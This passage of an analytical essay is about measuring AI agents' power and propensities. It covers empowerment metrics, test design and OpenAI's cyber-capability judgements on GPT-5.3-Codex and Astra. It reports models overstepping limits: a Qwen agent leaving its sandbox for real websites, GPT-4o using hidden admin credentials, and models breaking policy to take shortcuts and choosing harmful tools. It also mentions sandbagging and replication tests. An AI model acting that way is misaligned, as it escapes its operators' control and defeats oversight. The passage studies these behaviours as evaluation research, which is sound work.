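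Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends on an arbitrary choice of how far ahead to look, and that counting only the final state can miss some of the agent's control. For example, a painter can paint a wall red or blue today, and must repaint it black or white tomorrow. Tomorrow's wall has two possible colours, so empowerment is one bit, although the painter also controlled today's colour. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version of empowerment that counts whole paths instead of final states. The painter can produce four distinguishable paths, so this version gives two bits.

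This version still treats all distinguishable outcomes as equally important. A program that can choose among four desktop backgrounds has two bits of empowerment, and so does one that can choose among four sentences for a convicted prisoner. The analyst also has to decide which outcomes are distinct. If each background came in a light and a dark version, the program would have three bits if the analyst counted the versions separately and two if not.

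Like Turner's original measure, empowerment doesn't account for skill. A toddler who can reach the lift's buttons has the same two bits of empowerment as her mother, even if she doesn't know which button leads home. The definition treats the available actions, the rules of the world and the time horizon as fixed. If we use the result to measure how much the toddler could achieve, we ignore conversion and risk the vehicle fallacy.

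### Estimating empowerment for language models

A language model's actions include every text it could write, so nobody can check all the ways it might choose among them. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, instead estimate what they call effective empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\left[I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's policy, including its prompt and memory, $s_t$ is the current state, $a_t$ is the action the model takes there, and $s_*$ is a randomly chosen later state. The average is over the states the model visits. The formula doesn't maximize over ways of choosing actions, so it measures how much the model's observed choices affect what happens.

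To estimate effective empowerment, Song and colleagues record a model's sessions and convert the text into lists of numbers. They then train a pair of networks together to match a current observation with a later one from the same session, both with and without being given the model's action. The difference between the two scores indicates how much the action reveals about the future. In two simple games where the researchers could also calculate effective empowerment directly, the estimates ranked positions in nearly the same order as the direct calculations, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

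Because the measure relies on what the model did, it can miss latent power. If a model always takes the same action in a given state, its true effective empowerment there is zero, even if it could have taken many other actions. Agent B sorted the invoices and left the administrator's password alone, so the measure would not count what the agent could have done after logging in.

Song and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the models many different goals, so that the models have reasons to act in different ways. Their measure covers a sample of what a model can do when asked, but it still depends on which goals the researchers chose and on anything the model does unasked. On a set of web tasks that included an imitation of Reddit, a Qwen model went to outside websites, such as the real Reddit, in 40% of its sessions. It scored about as high on the measure as GPT-4o-mini and o3, although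 it did poorly at the tasks.

Song and colleagues say that this artificially inflated Qwen's score. It did inflate the score as a measure of skill at the tasks, but the score may be partly right as a measure of power, because an agent that can reach the public internet can affect more than one that can't. The other models presumably had the same connection, though. If so, Qwen scored higher than its skill would suggest because it used an opportunity that the others didn't, and anyone who used the scores to rank the models by power would commit the exercise fallacy.

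The estimate can also be high when a model controls very little. In a simulation of a shop's customer service, where the models passed only 3 to 7% of tasks, the smaller models invented invalid commands. These commands produced many different error messages, which the method counted as influence over the future.

For the simple games, Song and colleagues also calculated the maximum empowerment. As they added disks or boxes to make the games harder, the models' effective empowerment fell further below this maximum. Such a gap may mean that a model couldn't use its options or that it chose not to. Here the models' rewards also fell, which suggests a lack of skill, but an evaluator who had only the two empowerment figures couldn't tell which explanation was right.

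In return, the observed version captures skill, which the maximum leaves out. In one game, a model's score fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 when the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, though the rules and available moves stayed the same. The method can also identify moments when an agent becomes able to do more. In a modified shop website, GPT-4o had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use the administrator's panel. With a memory of one previous step, it logged in during 137 of 182 sessions. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones, although nothing in the method marked logging in as important. (The scores can be negative because they are approximations of mutual information, which itself is never negative.)

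Effective empowerment is therefore the only one of these measures that researchers have estimated for working language-model agents, and it is also the most exposed to the exercise fallacy. Song and colleagues propose it as a proxy for general capability, to use alongside tests of success. They also point out that the measure doesn't capture influence over what other agents believe, and that more options don't always help. For example, one good job offer may be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones.

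### Heitzig and Potham's metric of human power

A measure could include the agent's limitations without relying on whatever the agent happened to do. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, attempt this for people. They want to build AI systems whose objective is to increase human power, so they need a number for the system to increase. Their metric for a person $h$ in state $s$ is

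$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

The sum covers every goal $g$ that the person might have, where a goal is a set of states and $V_h(s,g)$ is the probability that she would reach it if it were her goal. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1 so that reliable control counts for more, and Heitzig and Potham set it to 2 in their experiment. With $\zeta = 2$, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power, while someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, each with two different outcomes of its own, has $\log_2(4 \times 0.5^2) = 0$ bits.

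The AI system doesn't try to learn the person's real goals, which Heitzig and Potham think can change and can't be identified with certainty. It does assume that with some probability she follows a habit or a social norm, and that otherwise she tends to choose better actions without always choosing the best. It also assumes that she has fixed expectations about what other people will do, and that she expects the system to take the worst action it hasn't promised to avoid. Heitzig and Potham chose this last assumption to give the system a reason to make promises, not because it is realistic.

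These assumptions can change the result considerably. A person who always reaches the floor she wants in the four-floor lift has two bits of power. If she instead presses the ground-floor button out of habit one time in five, whichever floor she wants, her power falls. She still reaches the ground floor every time she wants it, but she reaches each of the other floors only 80% of the times she wants it, which gives her $\log_2(1 + 3 \times 0.8^2)$, or about 1.55 bits.

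Extra options can reduce her power too. Suppose a panel has $k$ buttons, one for each goal, and she is about 20 times as likely to press the right button as any particular wrong one. With 19 buttons, she presses the right one a little over half the time and has about 2.4 bits of power. With 100, she presses the right one only 17% of the time, and her power falls to about 1.5 bits. Empowerment would rise from 4.2 bits to 6.6, because it doesn't account for how hard the right button is to find.

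The metric therefore handles conversion better than the maximum does, but including habits and norms can make it partly a measure of propensity rather than power. The honest treasurer, for example, could rob her employer but never would. If the AI system assumes that she would follow the norm against stealing even if she wanted the money, $V$ is close to zero for that goal, and she counts as having almost no power to steal. That is reasonable if she couldn't overcome the habit, but it commits a version of the exercise fallacy if she could set the norm aside whenever she chose. The formula treats both cases alike unless its user distinguishes them.

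So far, Heitzig and Potham have tried the metric only in a small grid world with one simulated person, who was stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the AI system learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This is evidence that the metric can produce helpful behaviour in a simple setting, but not that it measures real people's power accurately. To apply the metric to real people, the system would need a good model of the world and estimates of everyone's habits and expectations.

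The formula doesn't require $h$ to be human. Testers could estimate $V$ for a deployed language model by giving the model many goals and recording how often it achieved each one. They would have to set refusals aside, as Harding and Sharadin do, or the model's measured power would fall whenever its developer trained it to refuse more requests.

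## What would a test of power as a disposition have to do?

A test of power as a disposition would have to find out what an agent could bring about if it tried, under stated conditions and against stated resistance. It would also have to measure how often the agent tries, and report that separately. The choice of conditions depends on the purpose of the test.

### Three reasons to ask about power

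Lukes says he could find only one author, Morriss, who had asked what we need the concept of power for. Morriss distinguishes practical, moral and evaluative contexts.

In practical contexts, people want to know what others can do for them or to them. Lukes repeats Brian Barry's remark that the powerful people in any society must include those the CIA would want to bribe. Lukes thinks we carry mental maps of other agents' powers, and that we may also need to know what they might do in unexpected circumstances, under pressure or when behaving irrationally. Similarly, a bank deciding whether to connect an AI agent to its payment system needs to know what the agent could do with that access. The agent's clean record in a job without access to payments is weak evidence about this.

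In moral contexts, people want to know whom to hold responsible. Morriss thinks power matters here mainly as a defence. A suspect with an alibi couldn't have committed the crime, and a bystander who couldn't have prevented an accident has an excuse for not preventing it. But when we praise or blame people, he says, we look at their actions and omissions, not their powers. If a million pounds disappears from the bank, the investigator needs the logs to find out which agent sent it, because knowing that five agents could have done so only gives her a list of suspects.

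Lukes thinks Morriss doesn't go far enough. We hold politicians responsible for a housing problem that they could remedy but don't, which requires knowing what they could have done. In *Nobody to Shoot?*, Hayward and Lukes (2012) agree that people can also be politically responsible for an outcome that many of them contributed to, even if nobody was at fault. Lukes says in that dialogue that moral responsibility tends to concern the past, while political responsibility also concerns making a difference in the future.

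The bank's managers could be in the same position as the politicians. Suppose testers had reported that the agent could send money to strangers, and the managers had then connected it without any limit on transfers. The investigator would have to judge the managers' failure to set a limit as well as the agent's act, and the testers' report would be part of her evidence.

In evaluative contexts, people judge a whole society or institution. Morriss distinguishes being unable to meet one's own needs from being in someone else's power, since a person can suffer either without the other. Suppose a city lets an AI system allocate its council flats. A tenant who likes her flat is still in the system's power if it could evict her tomorrow without review. Counting evictions wouldn't reveal this, so a tester would have to find out what the tenant could do as well as what the system could, for instance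 by checking whether an appeal would succeed.

Forecasting harm is a practical purpose. It requires knowing what a system could do, and then how likely the system is to do it.

### Writing the specification

Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI purchasing agent can get a discount on office chairs. This goal suits a test because it is harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse. Before the first run, the testers write down what they are testing.

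| What they specify | In this example |
|---|---|
| Agent | One copy of a named model in a named harness, with email and a web browser |
| Outcome | The supplier accepts an order for 500 chairs at 10% below the list price |
| Conditions | The chairs are in stock, and the agent has the catalogue and permission to order |
| Resistance | Three suppliers with increasingly strict policies on discounts |
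| Budget | 20 emails, two working days and $5 of computing |
| Reliability | Success in at least 80% of runs |

Anwar and colleagues write a claim about a model's capability as $f|_A \approx g$. This means that over a stated set of inputs $A$, the model $f$ behaves like $g$, a function that does the task correctly. A claim about power needs more terms:

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{agent tries},\, c,\, r,\, b) \ge p \quad \text{for each } c \text{ in } C$$

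Here $c$ is one set of conditions from the range $C$, $r$ is the resistance, $b$ is the budget and $p$ is the required reliability. This is the conditional analysis with a success rate in place of guaranteed success. The claim is about ableness if $C$ contains only the actual conditions and $r$ is the resistance the agent actually faces, and about ability if $C$ covers a range of standard conditions.

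The testers have to name the harness because the model's success can depend heavily on it. Suppose the model gets the discount in 10% of runs without a harness and 70% with one, while the harness alone never gets it. Anwar and colleagues raise the possibility of dividing the credit with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each part adds over every order in which the parts could be combined. The model adds 10 points if it comes first and 70 if it comes second, so it gets 40. The harness adds 0 if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so it gets 30. They leave open whether this is the right formula. The company doesn't need to divide the credit, because it will deploy the model and the harness together.

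The number of copies matters too. Ten copies may succeed where one usually fails, but a supplier who gets ten similar emails in one morning will probably notice. The testers would therefore have to run the ten copies together to see whether they succeed.

The right standard of reliability depends on what happens if the agent fails. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, scores a set of hacking puzzles by pass@12, which credits a model if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. For attacks on web applications with known flaws, it uses the success rate of single attempts. A model can do well on pass@12 even if it usually fails, as it can under RepliBench's rule of one success in ten attempts. OpenAI wanted the stricter standard for web attacks partly because an attacker that succeeds consistently may escape systems that look for repeated attempts.

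OpenAI also acknowledges that its emulated network, Cyber Range, offers too little resistance in two ways. It has no defences or monitoring that could detect and disrupt an attack. It also contains less clutter than a network that has been in use for years, so the best route in is easier to find.

### Getting the agent to try

Next, the testers give the agent an opportunity and an explicit reason to take it. In the example, they instruct it to get the discount and tell it that the company won't buy the chairs otherwise. Since harnesses and time limits can change a score a lot, the testers should report the prompts, tools, compute and any extra training they used, and how long they spent looking for improvements. If the last change they tried raised the score, the agent can probably do better than the final figure.

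Testers also have to decide how to count refusals. On one set of biology questions, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and gets 45 of the other 70 right. It scores 45% if refusals count as failures and 64% if testers leave them out, as Harding and Sharadin propose. It scores 75% if refusals count as successes, which is how OpenAI counts them when deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The highest figure overstates the model's ability unless it could have correctly answered every question it refused. But counting refusals as successes ensures that a developer can't make a model look less capable by training it to refuse.

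The testers then vary the conditions, preferably one at a time. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues wrote versions of each task that each changed one thing from the baseline, such as adding an observer or making the rule against the shortcut vague. Vague rules raised the rate of shortcuts by 4.8 percentage points. The models completed 98.9% of the tasks when the official route was open, so few of those results reflect a lack of skill.

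When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official route, completion fell to 12.0%. They note that this version is harder to interpret, because taking the shortcut also depends on a model's capability. A model that left the task unfinished might have been unwilling to break the rule or unable to find a way round it. The researchers could have distinguished these two explanations if they had also run each blocked task with an instruction to use the shortcut.

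To measure propensity, the testers run the same tasks without the instruction. One figure won't be enough, because small changes can have large effects. In a follow-up to *Instrumental Choices*, two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. That fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers either reminded the models of the policy or gave them an approved way to report that they were stuck. When Sehwag and colleagues increased the pressure in PropensityBench, all the models chose harmful tools more often, but the increase differed between models, so a ranking made under light pressure may not hold under heavy pressure.

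### Chairs at a discount

Suppose the company tests two agents, E and F. The easy supplier gives the discount to anyone who asks. The firm supplier gives it only to a buyer who shows a cheaper quote from a rival, and the tough supplier also wants something in return, such as early payment. Each agent deals with each supplier 100 times after being told to get the discount, and another 100 times after being told only to order the chairs. These invented results show how many times each agent tried to get the discount and how many times it succeeded.

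| Agent, instruction and result | Easy supplier | Firm supplier | Tough supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, told to get the discount: succeeded | 98 | 90 | 62 |
| E, told only to order: tried | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| E, told only to order: succeeded | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| F, told to get the discount: succeeded | 96 | 45 | 4 |
| F, told only to order: tried | 82 | 80 | 78 |
| F, told only to order: succeeded | 79 | 35 | 3 |

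When told to try for a discount, E does at least as well as F against every supplier, and far better against the firm and tough ones. In ordinary orders, F gets 117 discounts and E gets 12, because F has a greater propensity to ask: it asks in 80% of those orders, and E asks in 5%. Someone who watched only the ordinary orders might wrongly conclude that F had nearly ten times as much power over suppliers.

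The instructed runs measure ability. By the 80% standard, E can get the discount from easy and firm suppliers, F can get it only from easy ones, and neither can get it reliably from a tough one. If the company had chosen a 50% standard, E would also have passed against the tough supplier. F's result against the firm supplier would have been unclear, because 45 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 55%. The testers should therefore choose the standard before they see the results, so that they can't pick one to get the answer they want.

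Ableness depends on which supplier the company uses. If it uses the easy one, the two agents are about equally able to get the discount today. If that supplier hires a tough sales manager tomorrow, F's chance of success falls from 96% to 4%, although F hasn't changed.

The uninstructed runs are also a check on the elicitation. F succeeded in 35 of the 80 ordinary orders in which it asked the firm supplier for a discount, or 44%, close to its 45% when told to try. If it had succeeded in 70 of those 80, the testers would know that something in their instructions was lowering its success rate.

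### A curve with two sides

An attempt rate like F's 80% applies only to the situations in the test. The researchers behind *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* instead treat a propensity as a position on a scale, which they estimate from a model's answers in many situations. They start from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate how able students are and how difficult the questions are. In one common version, the probability of a correct answer is

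$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the student's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ controls how sharply the probability of a correct answer rises with ability. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If $a$ is 1, a student whose ability is two units above the difficulty has an 88% chance.

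This curve never turns down, so anyone who uses it assumes that more ability can't make a correct answer less likely. That is reasonable for ability, but not for propensity. Suppose a model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the best choice is the 50% chance of $30. A model that is too cautious takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. The question therefore needs a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$ on caution, and the researchers multiply two curves, one for each limit:

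$$P(\text{correct}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

They adjust $A$ and $a$ so that the probability is 1 halfway between the limits and close to one half at each limit. In their example, the limits for this question are −3 and 1 on a scale where higher numbers mean more caution. If $a$ starts at 1, a model at −1 always answers correctly, a model at 0 answers correctly about 90% of the time, and a model at 3 does so 4% of the time. If the upper limit goes to infinity, so that no amount of caution is too much, the formula becomes the ordinary capability curve.

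An agent could seek too little power as well as too much. Suppose an agent has to audit a folder it can't open. If it is too reluctant to ask for access, it will hand in an incomplete audit. If it is too eager, it will ask for administrator rights when it only needs to read that folder. A tester who counts access requests would score the reluctant agent best, even though it failed at the job.

The researchers tried the method on 12 language models and four propensities: a preference for red over blue, caution about risk, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, which is the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. For each propensity they wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that mistakes would mostly reflect bias rather than lack of skill, and had GPT-4.1 estimate the limits. They then tested each model both with an instruction to be biased to one of seven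 degrees and without one.

In most cases, the measured propensity followed the instructions closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9. But GPT-4o and Nemo followed instructions to be more or less extraverted much less closely, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.12. Without any instruction, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on caution, close to the reckless end of the scale.

A high correlation is partly evidence that models do as they are told, so a better test is whether propensity helps to predict mistakes on other tasks. The researchers trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right. They scored it by how often it rated a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. On 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, adding ultracrepidarianism to the information about capabilities raised the average score from about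 0.68 to 0.69. On six existing benchmarks, including the SAT and the LSAT, adding information about propensities raised the score by 0.019 when the program was tested on a benchmark it hadn't been trained on, and the score rose for ten of the 12 models. When the program had been trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

These gains are small, but exam questions give a model little room to act on its inclinations. The researchers expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and social settings, which they haven't tested. They also acknowledge that it may take two numbers to describe a model's propensity.

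*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, from October 2026, extends the method to 28 propensities and 8,376 questions. Two of the propensities concern power. "Need for power" is a tendency to seek personal impact or control. "Power" as a value is a tendency to treat status and control over people or resources as desirable. Psychologists distinguish the two in people, but nobody has yet shown that the distinction applies to AI systems.

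GPT-4o wrote the questions, each with an intended pair of limits, and GPT-5.1 estimated the limits without seeing the intended ones. GPT-5.1's estimates matched both limits exactly on 30.5% of the questions and were within one step on both for 83.2%. Exact agreement was lowest, below 9%, on the questions designed to distinguish a neutral model from a mildly biased one. This is a serious weakness for detecting early signs of power-seeking, which would presumably be mild. The researchers have checked only whether the questions and limits are consistent, and say there is no ground truth about the right limits. They haven't yet used the battery to measure any AI system's propensities.

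### Objections to the test

Nobody can test a system under every condition. Anwar and colleagues point out that prompting and fine-tuning can bring out a capability but can't rigorously establish that a model lacks one. How to prove this without trying every input is one of their open questions.

The purpose of a test narrows the conditions it has to cover. The chair company cares only about suppliers it might use, so it can test a random sample of them and generalize to the rest. Random sampling doesn't work for a bank worried about theft, because a thief won't choose conditions at random. The bank's testers should look for the conditions in which the agent could do the most damage. They may still miss some, so a finding that the agent lacks a power remains provisional.

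Another objection is that some powers, such as the ability to start an epidemic, are too dangerous to test directly, so testers use substitutes. For one biology test, OpenAI asked scientists to write up 52 laboratory procedures they had used, with three questions about mistakes in each. Twelve experts with PhDs took the test, and OpenAI uses their 80th percentile score, 36.4%, as a rough threshold.

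Whether models appear to outperform experts can depend on the choice of substitute test. On a set of virology questions, every model in OpenAI's comparison beat the median expert, who scored 22.1%. On questions about published laboratory procedures, every model fell short of the median expert's 42%. Neither test involves physical laboratory work. Like RepliBench's separate tests of the parts of replication, these substitutes are more useful for ruling out a power than for establishing it.

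Results also go out of date. OpenAI has changed its own hacking tests several times since April 2025, adding new scenarios and removing puzzles that had become trivial. A detailed specification makes it easier to tell when a result is out of date. If the price of computing halves, for example, a test run on a $5 budget no longer shows what an agent can do with $5, and the testers know to repeat it. But a retest always comes after the change that made it necessary, so an agent may have a new power for some time before anyone measures it.

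The test records only behaviour, but it avoids the exercise fallacy because the testers use that behaviour as evidence for a claim about runs that nobody has carried out. That claim can turn out to be wrong. For example, the testers could use E's results with two of the suppliers to predict how often it would get the discount from the third, and then run those trials. If "E can get discounts from suppliers like these" only summarised what E had already done, no new result could contradict it.

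Motives are harder to establish this way than powers. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues examined 83 cases in which a model had clearly taken a shortcut to finish its task. In 74, the model had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or another document setting out the limits before it acted. This makes it less likely that the models hadn't seen the rules, but the researchers say it doesn't establish that the models understood them. Sandbagging would be a problem for measuring power too.

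### When a developer cannot rule a power out

Developers have to decide what to do before these questions are settled. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities, has a "High" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it by removing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, which it could do by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important security flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

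OpenAI used failures on tests to rule out a power. It had studied past attacks that caused severe harm by these routes and found that each required skill in finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It linked one test to each skill. Doing well on all three tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one, which helped OpenAI conclude that they weren't High. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out that it was High.

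Without such tests, "cannot rule out" would be a useless standard, because nobody can strictly prove that any model lacks a power. But a fixed threshold can make a small difference look decisive. OpenAI says that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, lacked the consistency required for High. On the web attacks OpenAI used to measure consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 90% of attempts and GPT-5.2-Codex in 87%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the gap is about three attempts. OpenAI also considered other evidence, so this gap may not have decided the classification.

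According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's precautions included safety training, automated monitoring and restricting advanced capabilities to trusted users. Fortune also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Altman is claiming that the model has a power, whereas OpenAI had decided to act as if it had one.

In August, OpenAI reached the same kind of judgement about a higher level. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out "Critical" capability in Astra, then unreleased. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and said it would slow Astra's development until it had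 the right safeguards.

Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that, after more tests, OpenAI now believed Astra did meet the threshold. It said that with "the right tools and access", Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This claim is about a disposition, so it could be true even if no copy of Astra ever attacked anyone. An Astra without those tools would have the ability but lack the ableness. To test the claim properly, an outsider would need to know which tools and what access OpenAI had in mind, and how often Astra succeeded. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which announced Astra's release two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, repeats the conditional wording.

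In this case, the extra evidence supported the precaution, but a developer has to act before it knows whether it will. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous power, and that releasing it without safeguards would then cause losses of $1 billion. The expected loss is $100 million, so safeguards that prevented it would be worth having even if they cost $50 million. If the chance were 1%, the expected loss would be $10 million, and the same safeguards would not be worth their cost. The hard part is estimating the chance, and the test can help with that even when it can't rule out the power.

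Precautions against misuse also hinder some people who have done nothing wrong. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. When this happens, a ChatGPT user may have to review the flagged action. If a company's software is running Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops.
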